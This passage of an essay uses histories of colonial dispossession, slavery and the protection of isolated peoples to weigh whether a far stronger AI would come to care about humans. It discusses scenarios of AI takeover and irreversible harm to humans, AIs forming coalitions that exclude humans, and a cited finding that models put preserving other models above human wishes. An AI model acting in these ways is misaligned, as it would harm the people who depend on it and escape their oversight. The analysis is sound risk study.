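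Other scholars put more weight on those causes. Newson, in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, considers killing, enslavement and changes to native economies alongside disease, and asks why some groups survived better than others. Those differences would be much harder to explain by disease alone. The historian David Jones criticises the idea, influential since the 1970s, that contact made the collapse inevitable. *Beyond Germs* also challenges explanations that rely on disease alone. None of this work yields a reliable percentage of deaths due to violence, and it probably can't, because enslavement and disease could both contribute to the same death, as when a man enslaved in a mine caught smallpox there and died.

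Las Casas and other critics persuaded the Spanish Crown to act. In 1542 the New Laws banned the enslavement of Indigenous people, though colonists often evaded them. Fifty years is a short lag compared with the others in the table. But a fall of 90% by 1600 works out at about 2% a year, and at that rate nearly two-thirds of the population would already have been gone by 1542. The loss was far worse in the Caribbean, where most estimates put the population before contact between 300,000 and 500,000, and about 22,000 people were left by 1570.

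Better treatment would have saved many of the Indigenous people who died, but even a well-meaning expedition in 1492 would have carried infections that nobody understood. Conscience could not have prevented some of this harm, because the powerful caused it before they knew they were doing so.

### Who is left to make a claim

English settlers took over the coasts where the Beothuk of Newfoundland fished, killed some of them, and brought tuberculosis. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829, and only a few hundred words of her language survive. In 2020 a museum in Edinburgh returned the skulls of her aunt and uncle to Newfoundland. No Beothuk nation remained to ask for them, so a chief of the Mi'kmaq, a neighbouring people, had campaigned for their return.

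Anyone who studies only the cases that lasted long enough to enter the record will overestimate how well things usually turn out, a problem statisticians call survivor bias. Suppose a state wrongs 100 peoples and destroys 60 of them, and 20 of the remaining 40 eventually win an apology or some land. A historian who looks only at the surviving peoples will find a success rate of 50%, but the rate among all 100 is 20%.

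The four historical cases all have this bias. The Meriam won their land partly because they were still gardening on it, while Australian law shuts out many peoples whom settlers drove off early. Lists of state apologies include none to a people with nobody left to demand an apology. Slavery also left fewer descendants to make demands. By 1807 ships had landed nearly eight million Africans in the Americas, yet according to Domingues da Silva and colleagues only about four million slaves were living there just before the bans, including those born there. Some of the others had become free, in Haiti for instance, but a great many had died without surviving children. Over the whole history of the trade, another 1.8 million people died before reaching land.

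This makes the convergence argument look better supported than it is. The strong have more often extended concern to peoples they failed to destroy, and we can't tell from the record how they would have treated the rest. It also gives a government a perverse advantage, because the more completely it destroys a people, the fewer complaints it will face.

A state can still acknowledge people who left no descendants, just as it can apologise for killing soldiers who died young. Some governments would no doubt be sincere. But nobody could accept the apology, and no payment could reach the people it was meant for.

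### Protecting peoples before contact

In 1996 officials from FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous agency, found a man living alone in the forest of Rondônia. Ranchers and their gunmen had probably killed the rest of his people. He refused all contact, so FUNAI kept outsiders away from about 8,000 hectares around him until he died in 2022. Nobody learned his name or what his people called themselves.

FUNAI was applying a policy that Brazil had adopted in 1987, after the agency's own field staff pressed for it. Since then the agency has generally tried to confirm where isolated groups live, mark off the land and leave them alone. Until 1987 its officials had tried to make peaceful contact with these groups before loggers or road builders reached them, and the people they contacted often died of influenza or measles. The Panará, whom officials contacted in 1973 as a highway approached, lost most of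 their members within a few years.

India has a similar policy for North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where perhaps 50 to 200 people live. A 1956 regulation restricts entry, and the government bans boats within five nautical miles. Officials used to bring coconuts as gifts, but stopped these visits in the 1990s. They had seen what happened elsewhere in the Andaman Islands, where the Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when Britain founded a penal colony in 1858 and about 50 remain. In 1880 a British officer seized six people from North Sentinel itself. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children back with presents.

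These policies are good evidence for the convergence argument because the people they protect did not demand them. The Sentinelese can shoot arrows at a boat, but they can't vote, sue or put political pressure on a minister, and they don't know that the policy exists. The same is true of Brazil's isolated peoples. But officials learned to leave isolated peoples alone by watching contacted ones die. The Sentinelese were protected in time partly because of what officials had learned from the deaths of the Great Andamanese, for whom protection came too late.

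India's ban has mostly held, with some serious lapses. In 2018 an American missionary, John Allen Chau, paid fishermen to take him to the island, and the Sentinelese killed him. In March 2025 another American landed, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach, and filmed his visit before the police arrested him. Either man could have brought an infection that killed everyone there.

India also gives up little by protecting North Sentinel, because the island has no harbour and hardly anyone else wants it. Great Nicobar, several hundred kilometres to the south, lies close to a major shipping route. A few hundred Shompen live in its forests, and many of them avoid outsiders. In 2022 the Indian government approved a container port, an airport and a new town on the island. India's concern for isolated peoples seems to weaken where their land is worth more, as the power explanation predicts.

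Brazil gives up more to protect isolated peoples, and its policy has been less secure. FUNAI has more than 100 reports of isolated groups and has confirmed fewer than 30. Loggers, miners and ranchers want much of the land, and President Jair Bolsonaro, who held office from 2019 to 2022, openly sided with them and weakened the agency. In June 2022 illegal fishermen murdered Bruno Pereira, a former head of FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples, and the British journalist Dom Phillips near the Javari Valley, which has more isolated groups than any other reserve. The policy survived partly because others defended it. In 2020, during the pandemic, a national Indigenous organisation persuaded the Supreme Court to order the government to keep outsiders away from isolated groups.

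Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups worldwide in 2025, most of them in Brazil, and warned that half could disappear within ten years. As a campaign group, it has reason to stress the danger, and uncontacted groups are by definition hard to count. But the policies in Brazil and India show that powerful states can protect people without having destroyed them first. Both states have to keep up that protection, and one bad decade could permanently undo it.

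### Can a wrong expire?

Where protection came too late, people usually ask next what the descendants are owed. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the answer can change with time. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* restates the view he first set out in 1992 that a situation that was unjust when it began may later be what justice requires, because circumstances have changed.

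Waldron imagines a dry plain where each group owns a waterhole. One group takes water from a neighbour's hole although its own is full, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every hole except the neighbour's. The neighbour would now have to share its water even if nobody had ever stolen any, so the intruders may keep using it. Waldron thinks something like this may have happened to land in New Zealand, Australia and North America. In an example from the University of Graz, settlers seized Indigenous land in 1865. By 2016 the population had grown and the environment had changed, so giving the land back might have been unjust to people who now depended on it.

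Waldron identifies a real difficulty. A family that bought a house in Auckland last year did not confiscate anything, and its children need somewhere to live. And he says only that an injustice *may* be superseded, which has to be shown case by case.

The main objection is that this rewards delay, since a government that wants to keep stolen land need only hold it until enough people have built their lives there. Delay can also save a government money. Because so many of the interned Japanese Americans had died by 1988, Congress paid nearly $800 million less than if it had given every internee the amount each survivor received.

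Waldron anticipated the objection in 1992 and answered that the passage of time alone changes nothing. In the new circumstances, he argued, the original owners would have had to share whether or not anyone had wronged them, so the thief gains nothing from the theft that he would not have been entitled to anyway.

This argument works for a drought, which nobody caused, but less well for colonies, whose governments recruited the settlers and sold them the land. The crowding that is supposed to excuse the theft was then partly a result of it. Some critics add that governments are still exercising the power they took, so the wrong is ongoing and can't yet have been superseded.

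Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, offers a more modest reply that accepts most of Waldron's argument. A claim to the land itself may lapse when other people come to need it, but a claim to repair for the wrong of taking it does not. If someone steals a car and a hospital now depends on it as an ambulance, the owner may have to let the hospital keep it, but the thief still owes the owner compensation. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends the possibility of redress against Waldron's thesis. Paying compensation also removes much of the reward for delay, provided that the debt grows while the wrongdoer waits. The award to the Sioux for the Black Hills carried only simple interest and grew far too slowly to remove that reward.

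Waldron's argument from changed circumstances justifies, at most, sharing the land fairly, which would not let its present owners keep all of it. Māori freehold land makes up a much smaller share of New Zealand's area than Māori do of its population, though individual Māori own other land too. Someone who defends the present distribution because everyone now needs a share still has to explain why the original owners' share is so small.

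## Would the causes of past extensions operate in a stronger AI?

Some people hope that an AI far more capable than its makers will come to care about them, much as powerful states came to condemn slavery and conquest. As an inference from history, the hope runs:

1. Over the past 250 years, powerful societies extended their moral concern to people much weaker than themselves.
2. General causes led them to do so, and would lead other strong agents to do the same.
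3. Those causes would operate in an AI much stronger than humans.
4. The AI would extend its concern to humans before doing them irreversible harm.
5. An AI that cared about humans would treat them well.
6. So an AI much stronger than humans would treat them well while it still mattered.

Few people in the dispute deny premise 1. The contingency explanation casts doubt on premise 2, because if British abolition depended on a dispute over colonial taxes and the persistence of some Quakers, another strong society might never abolish slavery. People who hold the power explanation can accept that the causes were general, but they should doubt that these causes would work on an AI unless humans kept some way of hurting or helping it. The convergence argument supports premises 2 and 3 by making reasoning the main cause. It gives little support to premise 4, since effective protection came anywhere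 from two years to more than three centuries after a harm began. Premise 5 could fail if the AI had enough other beings to care about, even though the premise sounds too obvious to need stating.

### Would a wiser AI be more moral?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from Singer's expanding circle. If people became more altruistic as their societies advanced, AIs might too, and by the time they could threaten us they might have the decency not to. Hendrycks answers that this would keep humans safe only if three things were true:

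- Reason can discover which moral claims are true.
- The true claims are good for humans if AIs apply them.
- AIs that know about morality act on it and not on something else.

If Huemer's realism is correct, it establishes only the first of these. If each of the three had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but it shows why Hendrycks thought it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three holding.

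A true morality might not be comfortable for humans. Hendrycks describes an AI that followed Kant as one that would not lie to humans or kill them, but might care little whether they had good lives in a world that AIs were building for themselves. An AI that followed John Rawls would ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Rawls thought this would protect the worst-off, but people who try the exercise seldom consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow, and an AI might leave humans out in the same way.

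An AI might also know what is right and not do it. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), mainly in relation to the people who will hold power after AI overtakes humans, but much of their reasoning applies to AIs as well. If believing that an act is wrong always makes an agent at least somewhat averse to it, then an agent that likes its present goals has a reason to avoid finding out what is wrong, just as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't have to motivate anyone, an agent could learn the truth and carry on as before.

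The prospects for agreement are worse if there are no moral truths independent of our minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think human moral views may be close together today partly because nobody has reflected for very long. Two people who start from the same spot can't be far apart after each walks ten metres, but they can be after 100 miles. An AI could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, and it might not start from the same moral views as humans.

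*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is more optimistic about moral ability, arguing that a superintelligence would probably surpass humans because it would lack limitations such as confirmation bias and weakness of will. But it also expects the AI's ethics to diverge from ours, perhaps until we could no longer understand them. We would then have trouble telling moral progress from a malfunction. We might also be unable to argue with the AI about ethics, which is a serious problem if Anderson is right that the powerful rarely see their own bias until the people they exclude challenge them.

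Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and gives his confidence in each. He has low confidence that morality rises with sentience, because power corrupts and because an AI could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He has high confidence that such an AI would put its own needs above those of humans. He is also confident in "recurprocity", the idea that an AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own more advanced successors would treat it well. Van Belle says there is no empirical evidence for any of the eight and offers the ratings mainly to start a discussion. They therefore show little except that Van Belle, who is quite hopeful about superintelligence, doesn't expect it to be good automatically.

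### What humans could threaten or offer

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that past moral progress is good evidence about the future. We judge history by values that it produced, so it is unsurprising that it seems to have moved towards them. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, because trading partners have reasons to conform, or because liberal states happened to win the largest wars. None of these causes has to continue in a world where human labour has no economic value.

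**Revolt.** Rebels in Jamaica and Algeria did damage that made them hard to ignore. Humans might keep some of that power, because AIs run on machines that people can smash. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, a blogger, points out that insurgents have often done great damage to much stronger enemies. The host, Daniel Filan, observes that humans would have more to destroy if AIs owned more valuable things, but that AIs might also be far better at guarding them.

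This leverage may not last. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, humans would be wise to demand a permanent safeguard while they still pose a threat, but it would have to work even when they could no longer enforce it themselves.

**Useful labour.** A planter who killed his workers lost his crop, and African workers in a French port could go on strike. Settlers in Newfoundland wanted the coast and had no use for Beothuk workers, so they had no economic reason to spare them. Hendrycks expects a very capable AI to gain little from cooperating with humans, just as humans gain little from cooperating with ravens. But being useful was also dangerous, since planters enslaved Africans because their work was valuable. An AI that didn't need human workers would have no economic motive to enslave them, so humans should probably worry more about being treated as the settlers treated the Beothuk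 than about being enslaved.

Weak groups have sometimes gained from outside powers, as Black Americans did from Soviet propaganda and Mauritius did from other states' votes at the United Nations. In a dispute between humans and an AI, the outside powers would be other AIs. Some of them might side with humans, but Hendrycks expects AIs to form groups that exclude humans. Van Belle cites a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues as a sign that current models already seem to put preserving other models above what humans want. If one system were far ahead of the others, humans would have no rival power to turn to.

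People can come to sincerely hold values they first adopted under outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it hard and its president announced a revelation that justified the change. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note. If AIs changed in the same way, they might keep following rules that humans had imposed on them even after humans could no longer enforce those rules. But the Mormons' neighbours went on disapproving of polygamy for decades, and humans may not be able to keep up pressure on AIs for that long.

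**A shared species.** In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood, a potter and abolitionist, produced a medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Nobody could ask an AI that. Cofnas traces such sympathy to natural selection, which favours helping a relative when

*rB* > *C*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. Between a human and an AI, *r* is zero, so no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not like AIs to treat them as they treat cows.

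Belonging to the same species as their captives didn't stop people from running slave ships, and some people do care about other species. But people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or speak up for themselves. Humans can explain to an AI what it is doing to them, which is an advantage over chickens if the AI has some reason to listen.

### A head start from human writing

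Humans are better placed than any earlier weak group in one respect, because AI developers train their models on the writing of societies that already condemn slavery and conquest. Huemer's reformers moved opinion forward one generation at a time, but an AI can start with the moral views that the abolitionists and the anticolonial movements established.

Models trained without modern writing show how much depends on the training text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913, and found that it was worse at predicting descriptions of later events than descriptions of earlier ones. That tested knowledge, but other period models have also picked up old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text written before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small one wrote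 about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and rank. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that Talkie, which was trained on text published before 1931, can repeat the racism of its time.

The Polish example is a single reply to a phrase that invited it, and a larger model given a neutral opening wrote a harmless birth notice. Still, a model that had read nothing later than 1750 would probably defend slavery about as fluently as today's models condemn it. That condemnation is good news for humans only if models act on what they have learned to write. A model can produce Wilberforce's arguments or a planter's on request, so its fluency is weak evidence about what it would do with power.

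Nearly all modern writing also takes for granted that a more intelligent species may use less intelligent ones, and an AI that learned this from us could apply it to us. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises a more immediate worry that, without careful adjustment, a model's values will default to serving the people with the most economic power.

An AI's first values may not last, either. Developers usually train a model further after it has learned from text, and Luo and colleagues warn that modern methods of further training bring modern attitudes into a model trained on historical text. If a little further training can change a model's attitudes in this way, it can presumably also undo a modern model's concern for humans. Assadi thinks the first advanced AIs will be easy to align, but he expects values to drift as people and AIs choose which systems to copy. Hendrycks is more pessimistic about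 the direction of the drift. Competition may favour less scrupulous AIs, because a company whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose AI never breaks it.

Because of this head start, the best precedents may be cases in which strong societies kept or lost their concern for the weak. Some lost it quickly. France restored colonial slavery in 1802, eight years after abolishing it, and Southern states took the vote away from most of their Black citizens within a few decades of the Fifteenth Amendment.

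### Would AIs respect human property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, which could give them a reason to leave humans' property alone even if they didn't care about humans. They would depend on property being secure, and seizing what humans owned would make it less secure for everyone, including themselves. He compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to divide it up, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

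He points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and industry after 1917 and industrial output fell by about 80%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause, but few economists would doubt that it did great damage.

Filan objected that AIs could choose to take property only from owners who no longer produced anything, which would leave useful AIs with nothing to fear. Assadi replied that useful AIs will later become obsolete, and that any AI expecting to live off its savings would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. This argument is close to Van Belle's recurprocity, but it relies on self-interest instead of hope. It works best if AI progress never stops and no group of AIs feels permanently safe.

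Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if one AI rapidly overtook everyone else, because that AI would not need anyone's trust. The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights to do so. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Colonial property law is a hard test for this argument. Settlers in Australia and North America had very secure property, much of it land their governments had taken from Indigenous peoples. These seizures didn't make settlers fear for their own farms, because the law treated their titles as different in kind from Indigenous occupation. Further seizures also gave their sons land to farm.

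Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest example of a total seizure that made economic sense. He thinks it happened because the gap in technology was enormous and the colonists and the Tasmanians had never shared a legal system. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the surviving groups and persuaded most of them to leave. The government sent them to an island in Bass Strait, where most died.

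The Cherokee are a better test because they did share a legal system with the people who dispossessed them. They had treaties with the United States, farmed with ploughs and had written a constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced the Cherokee west. Assadi blames the removal on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep squatters out. He argues that it was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars worse.

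He may be right about those harms, but his theory holds only if the seizure frightened American property owners, and there is little sign that it did. An AI could also make Jackson's mistake, because an agent that is rational about most things may still not see how breaking a promise to somebody weak will hurt it in the long run.

Even peaceful, legal transfers can take nearly everything. Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee and others to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and would sell the rest, in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this was economically rational, though he doesn't claim that it was just. Between 1887 and 1934 Congress turned reservations into private plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million, and much of that loss came from giving Native Americans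 individual property rights.

Assadi's best examples are rulers who left property alone. Some Indian princes kept their estates throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But he says the Aztec arrangement made Mexico easier to run, and the princes helped Britain in much the same way. Humans might have nothing comparable to offer a stronger AI.

The compensation of British slave owners in 1833 fits his theory much better. Members of Parliament were protecting their own property, and few of them saw the freed slaves as people with a similar claim. Fear of being next therefore protects those whom the strong see as being in their own position. AIs might put humans in the same class as older AIs, or in a separate class, as settlers did with the Cherokee. Property rights would make the first more likely, especially if AIs and humans had traded for a long time, but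 would not guarantee it.

### When a wider circle is bad for humans

Extending moral concern to freed slaves did not exclude anyone else from it. A planter had to pay wages, but he still counted for as much as any other man. Digital minds could be different because there might be so many of them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AIs that are conscious and have interests. A computer could copy such a mind in moments, and each copy might need far less energy than a human body.

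In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit more experience into each month, or feel more intense pleasure. An AI that aimed to maximize well-being would then have a strong reason to give them the energy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over all their resources and perish once they were no longer useful. Hendrycks also fears that a powerful utilitarian AI would replace humans with AIs.

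*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ideas. One is that a single digital mind might benefit more from a resource than any human could. The other is that many ordinary digital minds might outweigh humans because there are so many of them. The difference matters because someone who denies that any mind counts for more than a human can still face the second problem. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, billions of new digital citizens could drive the payment below what a human needs to live, and they could also outvote humans in every election.

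Many moral views don't require people to give up what they own to whoever would benefit most. An AI that respected rights could let humans keep their share even if others would gain more from it. But that right might lapse, as Waldron thinks claims to land can, because digital minds could arrive in far greater numbers than the newcomers to any colony. The reply to Waldron that whoever caused the crowding shouldn't gain from it also applies here.

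Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, this is nearly as good as giving digital minds everything. It could also be very good for humans, because digital minds might make the world vastly richer. If they made it a million times richer, the human share would be worth 100 times all the world's wealth today.

The strong have often been generous when they had to give up little, as Australia was with land that farmers didn't want. But they have also refused when they had almost nothing to lose, as Australian voters did when they rejected the Voice. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could expect to earn about $800 billion a year from their investments, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. An equally generous AI would give away 600 times the share that humans need under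 the compromise, but it might not spend any of it on humans.

An AI would also have to keep to the compromise after humans had lost the power to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it. They admit that designing minds to consent in advance raises moral questions, since most people would object to engineering a child that way. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that people will design digital minds never to complain about their servitude. Digital minds may therefore need protection before humans do.

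### Which would come first, concern or harm?

An invented illustration shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that an AI which doesn't yet care about humans has a constant chance per year of coming to care about them, at rate *e*, and a constant chance of doing them irreversible harm, at rate *h*. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*e* + *h*)*t*). Multiplying this by *e* and adding up over all times gives the probability that concern comes first:

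*e* / (*e* + *h*).

With an average wait of 150 years for concern and 30 years for harm, *e* is 1/150 and *h* is 1/30, and the probability is

(1/150) / (1/150 + 5/150) = 1/6.

| Change | Average wait for concern | Average wait for harm | Chance that concern comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 years | 30 years | 17% |
| Both 1,000 times faster | 55 days | 11 days | 17% |
| Concern five times faster | 30 years | 30 years | 50% |
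| Harm five times slower | 150 years | 150 years | 50% |
| Both of the last two changes | 30 years | 150 years | 83% |

An AI that thought 1,000 times faster might go through centuries of moral development in a few months. But if everything else it did also became 1,000 times faster, humans would be no safer. They would also have much less time to react, because the average wait until the AI either came to care about them or harmed them would fall from 25 years to nine days.

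Faster thought would help if it sped up reform more than harm. It might if the harm depended on building mines and power stations, which take time however quickly their designers think. But the arguments against slavery were centuries older than the abolition movement, so slow thinking was not the main obstacle to abolition. An AI could change its mind without waiting for an election, but it would still need something to make it act on an argument it already knew.

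The real rates would not be constant, and 1 in 6 is not a forecast. Harm would become more likely as an AI gained power, and a single event, such as a conflict with humans, could make harm more likely and concern less likely. For an AI that cared about humans from the start, the danger would be that it later stopped caring.

The result depends only on the ratio between the rate of harm and the rate at which concern develops, so slowing harm fivefold has the same effect as speeding up concern fivefold. Brazil and India slowed the harm to isolated peoples by keeping outsiders away, which didn't require every logger or missionary to care about them.
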